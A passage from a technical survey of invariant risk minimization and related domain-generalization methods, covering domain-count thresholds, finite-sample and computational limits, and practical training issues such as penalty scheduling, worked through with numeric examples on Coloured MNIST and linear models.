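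Each condition is necessary but not sufficient, so features that satisfy it may still depend on spurious factors. Enforcing the wrong condition can increase that dependence. In the third structure, a stable predictor may not exist, because the relation between features and label can change in any way.

Two versions of the two-bit task show the conflict between the first two structures. In the anti-causal version, Y generates the digit signal, and the share of examples with Y = +1 varies between domains. In the causal version, the digit signal generates Y, and the share with a digit signal of +1 varies. The signal is wrong 25% of the time in both. For domains where the varying share is 10% and 90%, the probabilities are:

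| Quantity | Anti-causal version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Digit signal is +1 | 30% and 70% | 10% and 90% |
| Digit signal is +1, given Y = +1 | 75% and 75% | 25% and 96% |
| Y = +1, given digit signal is +1 | 25% and 96% | 75% and 75% |

The digit signal satisfies class-conditional matching only in the anti-causal version, and it satisfies the IRM condition only in the causal version. In both versions, it violates the requirement that the overall distribution of the features match across environments.

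Wang and Veitch trained IRMv1 on four such domains, adding a colour signal that was wrong in 5% to 20% of cases. In the anti-causal version, IRMv1 relied heavily on colour. Its outputs imply an accuracy of 42.5% in a balanced test domain where the colour is wrong 90% of the time. They then weighted each example by P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y), where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution, so that every domain had the same label balance. With this weighting, IRMv1 relied almost entirely on the digit and reached the optimal 75%.

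The same weighting did harm in the causal version, where plain IRMv1 ignored colour but weighted IRMv1 always output 0. When the digit signal is +1, the probability that Y is +1 is 75% in both domains. Balancing the labels changes it to 87.5% in one domain and 56% in the other, which destroys the relationship that IRM relies on. Wang and Veitch report that researchers routinely balance the labels when they use IRM, often without documenting it. The problem doesn't show up in Coloured MNIST because its labels are already balanced, so both causal readings fit the data.

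Finding the right features does not guarantee a good predictor in the anti-causal case, since the best use of those features depends on how common each label is. The damage is limited, though. For a predictor f that uses only invariant features, the risk in a new domain e′ is

Rₑ′(f) = Eₑ[Pₑ′(Y)/Pₑ(Y) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

If no label becomes more than twice as common, the risk at most doubles.

Data augmentation avoids the choice between these conditions. Wang and Veitch prove that requiring the same representation for an input and its altered copies gives the best invariant predictor under all three structures, provided the alterations cover every value of the spurious factors and change nothing else. Changing the brightness of a retinal photograph meets the second requirement, but changing the colours in a picture of a bird may not, because colour can distinguish species.

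## How many domains are needed, and where they come from

A learner can check these conditions only in its training domains. Whether they also hold in a new domain depends on how many training domains there are and how they differ.

### The count in the original IRM paper

Arjovsky and colleagues address this for linear models in their Theorem 9. They assume that the label is a linear function of some causal variables, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of them. The d inputs are a linear mixture of these causal variables and other variables that may be correlated with the noise. They also assume that some linear map recovers the causal variables from the inputs. The data need not be Gaussian, and the domains need not come from any particular kind of intervention.

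A linear representation of rank r computes r independent features of the inputs. If a representation gives an invariant predictor across more than d − r + d/r training domains, and those domains are in "general position", then the theorem states that the predictor is invariant in every other domain that fits the model. For d = 10, the formula gives:

| Rank r | d − r + d/r | Domains needed |
|---|---|---|
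| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

(The theorem itself says "at least" this number, but the definition of general position requires more.)

To see why, let v be the weights of the learned predictor and γ the weights of the true rule, both expressed in terms of the inputs. If v is optimal on the features in domain e, then the representation maps the vector

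gₑ = Eₑ[XXᵀ](v − γ) − Eₑ[Xε]

to zero, where ε is the noise in Y. A representation of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, so the vectors gₑ from all the domains must fit into that space. General position means that they do not fit for any v other than γ.

The formula comes from counting equations. Fitting m vectors into a space of d − r dimensions imposes r(m − d + r) equations, and the learner can adjust only the d entries of v − γ to satisfy them. So wrong solutions generally disappear once r(m − d + r) exceeds d, which rearranges to m > d − r + d/r. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that training domains violate general position only in exceptional cases, which have probability zero if the domains' covariances vary continuously.

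IRMv1 outputs a single number, so its representation has rank 1. But the same predictor can sometimes also be written with a higher-rank representation, and then the lower number of required domains for that rank applies.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In the original linear example, with two inputs and a representation of rank 1, the formula requires four domains, but two were enough to rule out every predictor except Y = X₁ and the one that always outputs 0. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

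### A threshold set by the spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* criticises this count because nothing in the IRM objective controls r, and because the count grows with the number of inputs, which is very large for images. It derives a sharper threshold in a model of classification:

- The label Y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features are Gaussian with mean Y·μ and variance σ², the same in every domain.
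- The k spurious features are Gaussian with mean Y·μₑ and variance σₑ², which both depend on the domain.
- The input is a function of all these features that loses no information about them.

If that function is linear and there are more than k training domains, every useful linear solution to the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from exceptional cases. If there are k domains or fewer and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some solution uses the spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a predictor that uses them.

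With 4 invariant and 6 spurious features, the new threshold is 7 domains. Theorem 9 gives a threshold of 9 for a rank-4 representation of 10 inputs. If the 10 features are spread linearly over 1,000 pixels, the new threshold is still 7, but the one from Theorem 9 rises to 1,247.

The smallest interesting case has two training domains, two spurious features, Z₁ and Z₂, and one invariant feature, C, with mean 0.5Y. Suppose the labels are balanced and every feature has variance 1. The spurious means are (1, 0) in the first domain and (0, 1) in the second, so each domain has one informative spurious feature and one that is pure noise.

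Projecting the spurious features onto the diagonal gives (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, which has mean 0.71Y and variance 1 in both domains. The projection and the label therefore have the same joint distribution in both domains, so the projection passes the IRM and REx tests. It also passes tests that require the feature distribution to match across domains, either overall or within each class. The best predictor that uses both the projection and C has log odds of C + Z₁ + Z₂.

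ERM gives exactly the same predictor. In the pooled data, the spurious features contribute odds of

(e^Z₁ + e^Z₂)/(e^−Z₁ + e^−Z₂) = e^(Z₁ + Z₂)

so no function of the features has a lower average risk. The penalties in IRMv1 and V-REx are both zero for this predictor, and increasing λ changes nothing. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the spurious means are as in training and when they reverse to (−1, 0) or (0, −1):

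| Features used | Training domains | Reversed domains |
|---|---|---|
| C | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Z₁ + Z₂ | 76.0 | 24.0 |
| C + Z₁ + Z₂ (ERM, IRM and REx) | 80.7 | 38.6 |

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that even the predictor that uses only spurious features can be more accurate in training than the invariant one whenever there are at most k domains and the projected spurious signal is strong enough. In the paper's simulations with many spurious features, such a predictor kept this advantage until the number of domains was close to the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

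A third domain with spurious means (1, 1) solves the problem here. Z₁ + Z₂ then has mean 2Y in the third domain and Y in the other two, and no other direction gives equal means in all three. A third domain with means (0.5, 0.5) would not help, because Z₁ + Z₂ would have mean Y there too. This is one of the exceptional cases, in which the new domain's mean is a weighted average of the others.

If the noise in the spurious features differs between the domains, IRM and REx allow different directions. Suppose σₑ² is 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second. Among predictors that use only spurious features, one based on Z₁ + 4Z₂ satisfies the IRM constraint, while one based on Z₁ + 2Z₂ has the same error rate in both domains.

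In this model, requiring both linear IRM and equal risk is much stronger than requiring either alone. Let the log odds of a linear predictor have mean Y·mₑ and variance vₑ given the label. With balanced labels, linear IRM requires vₑ = 2mₑ, so the risk depends only on mₑ. Equal risk then requires mₑ, and so vₑ, to be the same in every domain. But vₑ includes σₑ² times the sum of the squared weights on the spurious features, so if σₑ² differs between even two domains, those weights must be zero. This argument holds only if all the spurious features in a domain have the same variance, which is unlikely in real data.

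An experiment in the same paper supports the threshold. It used three invariant and six spurious features. The best invariant predictor had an accuracy of 71.9%, while a predictor using the spurious features could reach 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six domains, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed, although it occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned.

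### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

With nonlinear representations, even more domains may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that follows one rule near the training data and another elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each label in each training domain, large enough to contain almost all the examples with that label.
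2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, as ERM would.

For example, with 100 spurious features of variance 1, a typical training point is about 10 units from its mean. Balls of radius 14.1 leave out at most about four training points in a million. The predictor therefore matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data, and the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the error rates are both tiny. The predictor has a lower risk than the invariant one on the few points outside the balls, so a penalised objective can favour it.

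Suppose the spurious mean in a test domain is 20 units from the centre of every ball. A typical test point is then about 22 units from each centre, so nearly all the test data fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%. For this failure to occur, the new mean has to lie far from every ball, for example at the negative of the sum of several training means. Reversing the mean of one training domain is not enough, because a ball already covers that region.

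The theorem shows that such predictors exist and that the training objective barely penalises them, but it does not establish that gradient descent finds them. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on domains that hardly overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The construction is also much easier to detect with fewer spurious features. With ten features and balls scaled in the same way, up to about 3% of the training points fall outside them.

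One remedy would be to train on domains that cover the whole range of possible test domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that ERM or group DRO should then do just as well, so IRM would add little.

### When two domains are enough

Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which two domains suffice. They consider a family of domains indexed by a parameter θ, such as the probability that the colour is wrong in the two-bit task. They assume that inputs and labels take finitely many values and that the probability of each combination is an analytic function of θ (a power series describes it near every point). They show in Proposition 8 that, for almost every choice of two or more training domains, a predictor passes full IRM in those domains if and only if it passes throughout the family.

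A finite input space allows only finitely many representations, since each one groups input values together. If a grouping is not invariant over the whole family, the difference in the mean of Y between two domains is an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere, so it is zero only for an exceptional set of domain pairs. The union of these exceptional sets over all such groupings is still exceptional, so two domains chosen at random almost surely avoid it. The two-bit task has only 15 groupings to consider.

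Continuity in θ is not enough, even with infinitely many training domains. Suppose the colour's error rate is 15% for every θ up to ¼, then rises steadily to 90%. Colour would look invariant to a learner trained on every domain with θ below ¼. Kamath and colleagues prove in their Proposition 7 that such families of domains exist. An analytic function cannot behave this way, because if it is constant on an interval it is constant everywhere.

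The Gaussian model needs more than k domains, even though its distributions also vary analytically, because its inputs are continuous. Continuous inputs allow infinitely many representations, so for each pair of domains some feature looks the same in both. For the means (1, 0) and (0, 1), Z₁ + Z₂ is such a feature, and a different pair of means would have a different feature. Kamath and colleagues' result for infinite input spaces therefore requires a set of training domains with positive measure, which means infinitely many domains. Their result for linear IRM requires this even when the inputs are finite, because linear IRM does not reduce to a finite list of groupings.

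With only two domains, IRM can also fail by coincidence. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example in which X₁ causes Y, Y has variance 1, and X₂ = hY + noise of variance 1. The weight in a regression of Y on X₂ is h/(h² + 1), which equals 0.4 at both h = ½ and h = 2. If these are the two training domains, both X₁ and X₂ pass the IRM test. Adding a third domain with h = 1 would make X₂ fail, because the weight there is 0.5. REx would reject X₂ with just the first two domains, since the squared error is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other.

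### How much data each domain needs

All these results assume unlimited data in each domain. With finite samples, even a truly invariant predictor appears to vary slightly between domains. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit domains in which the digit indicates the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Linear IRM finds the digit-only predictor. To imitate sampling error, they then change the digit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour's by up to half a percentage point. Linear IRM's only remaining solution is a predictor that always outputs 0.

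IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such differences. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ with the amount of data, but slowly enough that the penalty does not respond to sampling error. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Ahuja, Wang and others that requires the IRM constraint to hold only approximately and bounds the number of samples needed to get close to the result with unlimited data. In that analysis, IRM has an advantage over ERM only when the domains overlap substantially.

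The number of examples needed also depends on how much the domains differ. If the colour is wrong 10% of the time in one domain and 20% in another, about 225 examples from each are enough for the expected difference to be three times its standard error. If the rates are 14% and 16%, about 5,700 from each are needed. Two very similar domains may therefore satisfy Proposition 8 but be of little use in practice.

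Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, give guarantees for finite samples in linear regression. Their method minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(β) + γ · Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} · Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − β·X)Xⱼ])²

over the weights β, where 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} is 1 if the predictor uses input j and 0 otherwise. For each input in use, the penalty checks whether the prediction error is still correlated with that input in any domain. IRMv1 instead combines these correlations into one weighted sum per domain, so a positive one can cancel a negative one.

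With a large enough γ, the method recovers the true weights under a condition that is close to the weakest possible. If a set of inputs includes a variable that is correlated with the noise in Y on average over the domains, then regressing Y on that set must give different weights in at least two domains. Two domains can be enough, however many inputs there are. With enough data, the estimation error then falls at the best possible rate for ordinary linear regression.

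In the original linear example, this objective selects exactly Y = X₁ once γ exceeds about 158, whereas IRMv1 still gave X₂ a weight of 0.23 at λ = 1,000. They differ because the factor 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} does not shrink with the weight, so a small weight on X₂ gets nearly the same penalty as a large one.

### Why the search can be hard

That factor also makes the objective discontinuous, and finding its minimum with certainty can require searching every subset of the inputs. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets.

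Gu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. They study the problem of deciding, given the exact covariances in two domains, whether some set of inputs has the same nonzero regression weights in both. They show how to convert any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into an instance of this problem, so that each solution of the logical formula corresponds to an invariant set. The problem is therefore NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of inputs. It remains NP-hard when the domains differ enough to identify the right answer, and more data cannot help because the covariances are already exact. They also show that even a reasonably accurate approximation is hard to compute in the worst case.

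Realistic problems may be easier than the worst case. Gu and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the pooled squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. The penalty is heavier for inputs whose inclusion makes the regression change more between domains. One setting controls how much computation goes into estimating these changes, and another moves the solution smoothly from ordinary least squares to the causal weights. With little computation, the method finds the causal weights only if the relationships among the variables have a suitably simple structure.

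### Domains drawn at random

Domains can also be treated as random draws from a family, with the aim of finding a predictor that does reasonably well throughout that family. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) show in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that the number of domains needed then depends on the domain shattering dimension. They show that this is closely related to the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. Any class that is learnable from a single distribution in the standard theory is also learnable in this setting.

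This is more encouraging than the threshold of k + 1 domains, but it requires the training domains to come from the same family as the test domains. The goal is also different, since a predictor may reach a reasonably low error while using a spurious feature. If colour is misleading in only a few domains in the family, the learner may need to sample many domains before it sees one of them.

In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a trade-off for ERM in which the number of samples needed in each domain falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a minimum that adding domains cannot reduce. However, the proof assumes that the best single predictor for the pooled data has an average loss no higher than that of predictors fitted to each domain separately. In general, its loss is at least as high. For example, if the label rule reverses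 between two equally large domains, each domain can have a perfect predictor, but any single predictor is wrong half the time on average. The result is therefore safe only when one predictor is best in every domain, in which case there is much less need for an invariance penalty.

Zheng (2026) argues in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* that stronger regularisation can compensate for small samples. However, the proof of the paper's main bound changes the scale of the permitted error partway through without justification.

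### Where domain labels come from

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest defining domains by location, time, measuring equipment or experimental conditions. Datasets often already record this information, such as which hospital took a scan or which camera took a photograph. The theory gives three criteria for choosing among these options.

The domains must differ in how the spurious features relate to the label. If one hospital's data is split at random into ten parts, all ten have the same distribution, so they count as only one domain. Splitting the data by ward or month may add real variation, but leaves fewer examples in each domain.

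Second, the division must preserve the relationship the learner is meant to find. Splitting the data by the label, or by an effect of the label, can destroy it. In the original linear example with s = 10, suppose one domain holds the examples with positive X₂ and another holds the rest. X₂ is more likely to be positive when the noise in Y is positive, so at X₁ = 0 the mean of Y is about +2.4 in the first domain and −2.4 in the second, although it was 0 before the split. The relationship Y = X₁ is no longer invariant, although the mechanism that generates Y has not changed.

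Third, the division into domains should suit the method. For instance, if each annotator is a domain, some domains may have more random label errors than others. In regression, IRM tolerates this difference if the errors average to zero, but REx may not. If the labels are binary, random flips pull the mean of Y towards the midpoint between the two labels, so even IRM may reject the right predictor.

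### Inferring the domains

When no such record exists, one can try to infer the domains from the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) proposed a method for this in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep the model fixed and divide the examples into groups so that the IRMv1 penalty on the model is as large as possible.
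3. Treat the groups as domains and train a new model with an invariance method.

The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows why this can work. The ERM predictor always has the same sign as the colour signal, so scaling up its predictions would reduce the loss on examples where the colour matches the label and increase it on the rest. The penalty depends on the sum of these effects within each group, so it is largest when one group contains all the examples where the colour matches the label and the other contains all those where it doesn't. The colour is then wrong 0% of the time in one group and 100% in the other, while the digit is wrong 25% of the time in both, so IRM drops the colour and keeps the digit.

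The same steps fail when the reference model relies mainly on the stable feature. In the version where the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour is wrong 20% or 25% of the time, the ERM predictor has the same sign as the digit signal. The method therefore splits the examples by whether the digit is right, which makes the digit look unstable and the colour look stable. IRM then relies on the colour, and its accuracy falls to 10% in a test domain where the colour is wrong 90% of the time.

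The impossibility proof by Lin and colleagues, described in the background section, means that no refinement of the splitting rule can remove this problem in general. Any method that sees only the pooled data must split their two versions of the task in the same way, even though shape is stable in one and colour in the other. Creager and colleagues' method keeps shape in both versions, which is correct in the first. In the second, its test accuracy would be about 10%, compared with the 80% that ERM reached.

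Additional information about each example can resolve the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses information z, such as the time or place of collection, that need not name a domain directly. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe ZIN as training two parts of the model against each other. One part assigns each example to domains based on z and is trained to make the IRM penalty as large as possible. The other part, the predictor, is trained to keep the sum of the risk and the penalty low.

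Because the assignment depends only on z, it cannot simply separate the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If z is the date of a photograph and colour predicts the label more reliably over time, splitting by date recovers domains like those in Coloured MNIST. If z is unrelated to the reliability of either signal, every group has the same distribution and the split gives no information about which signal is stable. If z is an effect of the label, splitting by it can destroy the invariant relationship, as splitting by X₂ did. The user must therefore still know something about how z relates to the data, although this is easier to supply than a full set of domain labels.

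Wang, Lai and Zhong extend this contest to the penalty weight, both with and without known domains. A second network sets λ and is trained to increase the penalty, while the predictor is trained to reduce the total loss. They also penalise the absolute size of the gradients instead of the usual square, which they argue better preserves sharp differences between features. Their method outperformed the same approach with a fixed λ in most of their experiments.

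The theory behind the learned λ has two weaknesses. First, the penalty is never negative, so the second network can always increase its objective by raising λ, and at the equilibrium λ is as large as the network's limits allow. Those limits then determine the strength of the penalty, as λ did before. Second, the convergence theorem uses step sizes that shrink so fast that the total distance travelled is finite. Training therefore converges, but the theorem does not guarantee that it converges to the equilibrium.

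## Training neural networks with invariance penalties

Most results so far describe predictors that minimise an objective exactly. A neural network instead starts from random weights, takes small steps based on batches of examples, and often has enough parameters to memorise its training set. Any of these can stop an invariance penalty from working, even when the training domains differ in the right way.

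### The training loop

One step of IRMv1 works as follows:

1. Draw two independent batches of examples from each training domain.
2. Multiply the network's outputs by a dummy number w, which always equals 1, and compute the average loss on each batch.
3. Differentiate each average loss with respect to w. This gives two estimates of the derivative, g and g′, for each domain.
4. Add up the losses over the domains, then add λ times the sum of the products g · g′.
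5. Differentiate this total with respect to the network's weights and update them.

The last step differentiates a derivative, so it takes more computation than an ordinary training step. V-REx needs no second derivative. In its usual form, it draws one batch from each domain, computes the average loss on each batch, and adds λ times the variance of these averages to their sum. When Krueger and colleagues raise λ during training, they lower the learning rate in proportion, which stops the larger penalty from making the parameter updates larger.

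Without the second batch, noise in the estimates would inflate the squared derivatives. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, the digit-only predictor has a true derivative of 0 in each domain, but the derivative for a single example is −0.25 if the digit signal is right and 0.75 if it is wrong. With one batch of 20 examples per domain, the squared estimates add up to 0.0188 on average for the digit-only predictor and 0.0174 for the ERM predictor, so the penalty would favour the ERM predictor, which uses colour. Multiplying estimates from two independent batches gives the correct averages, 0 and 0.0036.

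V-REx has a similar bias. If the loss varies between examples with variance σ², the average loss on n examples has variance σ²/n. With m domains, this noise adds (1 − 1/m) times the average of σ²/n across domains to the expected penalty. For the digit-only predictor, σ² is 0.1875, so with two domains, batches of 100 and λ = 10,000, the noise adds 9.4 to an objective that should be 0.75.

Training can reduce this false penalty by making the predictions less confident, since a predictor that always outputs 0 has the same squared error on every example. Here, the best digit-only outputs shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.013, but with batches of 25,000 they shrink only to ±0.43. Using two batches per domain would also remove this bias. With two domains, one can multiply the difference in risk between the domains on their first batches by the difference on their second batches, then divide by four.

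### When to apply the penalty

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that IRM and REx are very sensitive to when the penalty starts. On Coloured MNIST, the best results came from raising the penalty weight sharply after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data). An exponential schedule did significantly worse, though still better than guessing. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant output, which hinders further learning.

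A model with one weight shows how IRMv1 can get stuck. Let the prediction be aX₁, where X₁ is the digit signal from the two-bit task. With half the squared error as the loss, the objective in each domain is

½(a² − a + 1) + λ · a²(a − ½)²

The penalty is 0 at the best value, a = ½, but also at a = 0. Once λ exceeds 16, the objective has a second, local minimum near 0. At λ = 10,000, this minimum is at about a = 0.0001, and a peak at about a = 0.25 separates it from the best solution. Gradient descent with small steps ends near 0 if it starts at a = 0.2, but reaches ½ if it starts at a = 0.3. Training without the penalty at first can raise a beyond the peak.

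V-REx has no such peak in this model, because any predictor that is a multiple of the digit signal has the same risk in both domains. It can still stall training if the network has learned the colour but not yet the digit, since suppressing the colour then leaves the network little to predict with.

If the penalty starts too late, a large network may already have memorised every training label, including the randomly flipped ones. Suppose it gives each training label a probability of 99.9%. The cross-entropy is then 0.001 in every domain, so the variance of the risks is 0. The IRMv1 derivative is −0.007, and its square is about 0.00005. Both penalties are close to 0, yet the network may still use colour to classify new images. Krueger and colleagues observed this with ERM on Coloured MNIST, where long enough training minimised both penalties although neither was part of the objective. Group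 DRO also loses its training signal when a network fits every group perfectly, which is one reason Sagawa and colleagues combined it with a strong penalty on large weights.

Krueger and colleagues looked for the best time to raise the penalty by tracking the gap between accuracy on the training data and on a validation set in which colour matched the label 85% of the time, the average rate in training. Test accuracy was highest when they raised the penalty just as this gap began to grow. The growing gap is a clear sign of memorisation here, because colour and shape cannot predict new labels with more than 85% accuracy.

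They suggest that successful training has two stages: the network first learns predictive features, and the penalty then selects the stable ones or adjusts the features to make them more stable. A user could use this to decide when to apply the penalty without test data. However, they formed this hypothesis from runs on Coloured MNIST and say it needs testing on a different task.

### Exact invariance on a finite sample

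Although a large network can satisfy the constraints by memorising, a small model may be unable to satisfy them. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, changing the error rates in three two-bit domains by up to half a percentage point left the zero predictor as the only solution to linear IRM. With 7,500 examples per domain, the standard error of the digit's error rate is half a percentage point, so deviations of this size are common.

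The solution disappears because each domain imposes one equation on the two weights. With the true error rates, weights of 0.5 on the digit and 0 on the colour satisfy all three equations. After the changes, the first two domains share a nonzero solution with weights of about 0.40 on the digit and −0.08 on the colour. These weights don't satisfy the third domain's equation, so only the zero predictor satisfies all three. With real data, a penalty should therefore allow for differences as large as the sampling error. Kamath and colleagues advise raising λ slowly as the data grow, but they give no formula for how fast.

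### A game between the domains

The game proposed by Ahuja and colleagues, which averages one classifier per domain, has no penalty weight to choose. One version also trains a shared representation. The other gives the classifiers the original inputs. Test accuracies in per cent over ten runs were:

| Dataset | Game with original inputs | Game with trained representation | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
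| Coloured MNIST | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| Coloured Fashion MNIST | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |
| Coloured Desprites | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 |
| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 10.9 |

The game's results varied less between runs, but the game was clearly more accurate than IRMv1 only on Coloured Fashion MNIST, which uses pictures of clothing. On Coloured Desprites, which uses simple shapes, all three methods were close to the accuracy of guessing.

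A theorem in the same paper supports using the original inputs, but it covers only representations that keep all the information in the input, including the colour. In the two-bit task, the best prediction from both signals differs between domains, so this version of the game has no equilibrium if the classifiers are unrestricted. When the domains take turns fully optimising their classifiers, the average alternates between the two domains' best predictors, while the classifiers move further apart each round.

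Ahuja and colleagues also saw oscillations. On Coloured Fashion MNIST, training accuracy eventually swung between about 88%, when the predictions followed colour closely, and 75%, when they barely followed it. They stopped training once the accuracy fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The reported results therefore depend on a stopping rule that favours lower training accuracy, which helps only if the most predictive feature is spurious.

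### Constraints instead of fixed penalties

IRMv1 can need very large penalty weights, which make training slow and unstable. Huh and Baidya instead used the augmented Lagrangian method. For each constraint, this method adds a multiplier times the violation to the objective, and it repeatedly adjusts the multiplier in proportion to the remaining violation.

For example, suppose we want to minimise (x − 1)² subject to x = 0. Adding a penalty of 10x² gives x = 0.09. With the same penalty weight and a standard update of the multiplier, x falls to 0.008 after one update and 0.0008 after two.

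Huh and Baidya found that the augmented Lagrangian greatly improved IRMv1's accuracy on Coloured MNIST. They also tested it on images that combine a coarse wave pattern, whose orientation is a stable cue, with a fine one, whose orientation is not. On these images, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 52% with a fixed penalty to 77% with the augmented Lagrangian, compared with 86% for a network trained on data with an uninformative fine pattern. With the fixed penalty, IRMv1 collapsed to an output of 0 even when the penalty started late in training, so delaying the penalty does not always prevent this failure.

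The method works best when finite multipliers can balance the training risk against the constraints. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, multipliers of about 10.5 and −10.5 do this at the digit-only predictor. In the original linear example, no finite multipliers do this at Y = X₁. A small weight on X₂ can lower the training risk but changes neither constraint to first order, so the multipliers would have to keep growing.

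### Pareto optimisation

A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor improves one objective without making another worse. A weighted sum of objectives can miss some of these predictors, whatever the weights. Suppose three predictors have the following risks and penalties:

| Predictor | Risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are Pareto optimal, but no choice of weights on risk and penalty selects C. If the weights add up to 1, C always scores 0.6, while at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or less.

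Chen and colleagues avoid this limitation by changing the weights during training. Their method, PAIR, first trains with ERM alone. It then adjusts the weights to make the risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty inversely proportional to a set of preferences, usually 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹². If the risk is 0.5, the targets for the two penalties are 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻¹³. With 25,000 examples per domain, sampling noise alone would contribute about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the V-REx penalty of the digit-only predictor, far more than the target. In practice, PAIR therefore pushes the penalties as low as possible without letting the risk rise too far.

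The version of PAIR that computes the weights from the final classifier's gradients reached 69.2% accuracy on Coloured MNIST and 83.7% on the variant with a more reliable digit. Both results are two to four percentage points above IRMX with fixed weights, but less than one point above V-REx.

PAIR helped more in a regression task where Y = sin(X₁) + 1 and X₂ is irrelevant. Where the two training domains overlapped, for X₁ between −2 and 2, the predictions of IRMv1 and V-REx still depended on X₂, while PAIR almost recovered the correct function. Chen and colleagues also found PAIR fairly insensitive to the exact preferences, which makes it easier to tune than IRMX.

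### Learning the features first

One possible response to these difficulties is to separate learning features from choosing which ones to use. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) does this by building a varied set of features before applying any penalty. The network is trained in several rounds, and each new round uses data arranged so that the features from earlier rounds do not help, which forces the network to find others. A final network then learns to represent all the features together. Starting from this network helped six existing methods on Coloured MNIST and made their settings easier to choose.

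A network may already learn enough features through ordinary training. When Krueger and colleagues trained one with ERM on Coloured MNIST, its accuracy was 85% in training and 15% in the test domain after a few epochs. But its accuracy on greyscale images kept improving, so it was still learning about shape even though colour dominated its predictions.

If a network has already learned the useful features, refitting the last layer, which combines them into a prediction, may be enough. In the two-bit task, ERM gives the digit a weight of 0.29 and the colour a weight of 0.60. Refitting only these two weights on data where the colour is wrong half the time changes them to 0.5 and 0, which raises the test accuracy from 10% to 75%.

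Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this idea in 2022, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept the features from ordinary training and refitted the last layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature did not predict the label. This matched or outperformed much more complex methods on standard tests. The main drawback is that someone has to identify the spurious feature and collect or select suitable examples.

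Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They argue that the main obstacle is fitting a robust predictor to the features, and that a little labelled data from the test domain is enough to refit the last layer well. When there is no such data, they propose adjusting the features separately in each training domain and then fitting one linear predictor to the adjusted features from all the domains.

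Large pretrained models suit this approach because they already contain many features. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* uses V-REx to fit a single direction in a language model's activations. This involves far fewer parameters than training the whole model, which makes memorisation harder. But refitting cannot recover information that the model's features have lost.

### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

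Practitioners usually choose a setting by comparing models on held-out examples from the training domains. This tends to select too small a λ, because a spurious feature that helps in training also helps on those examples. In the two-bit task, for example, the ERM predictor scores better on held-out examples than the digit-only one.

With at least three domains, one can instead hold out a whole domain, but it must differ enough from the others. Suppose the colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the training domains. If it is wrong 30% of the time in the held-out domain, ERM's risk there is 0.371, still slightly lower than the digit-only predictor's 0.375. If it is wrong 40% of the time, ERM's risk rises to 0.474, and the digit-only predictor is correctly preferred.

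Chen and colleagues propose choosing models by the size of their invariance penalties as well as their validation accuracy. The table shows the effect on Coloured MNIST when the test domain is the one with reversed colours. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Training method | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen by accuracy and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | 10.0 | 10.9 |
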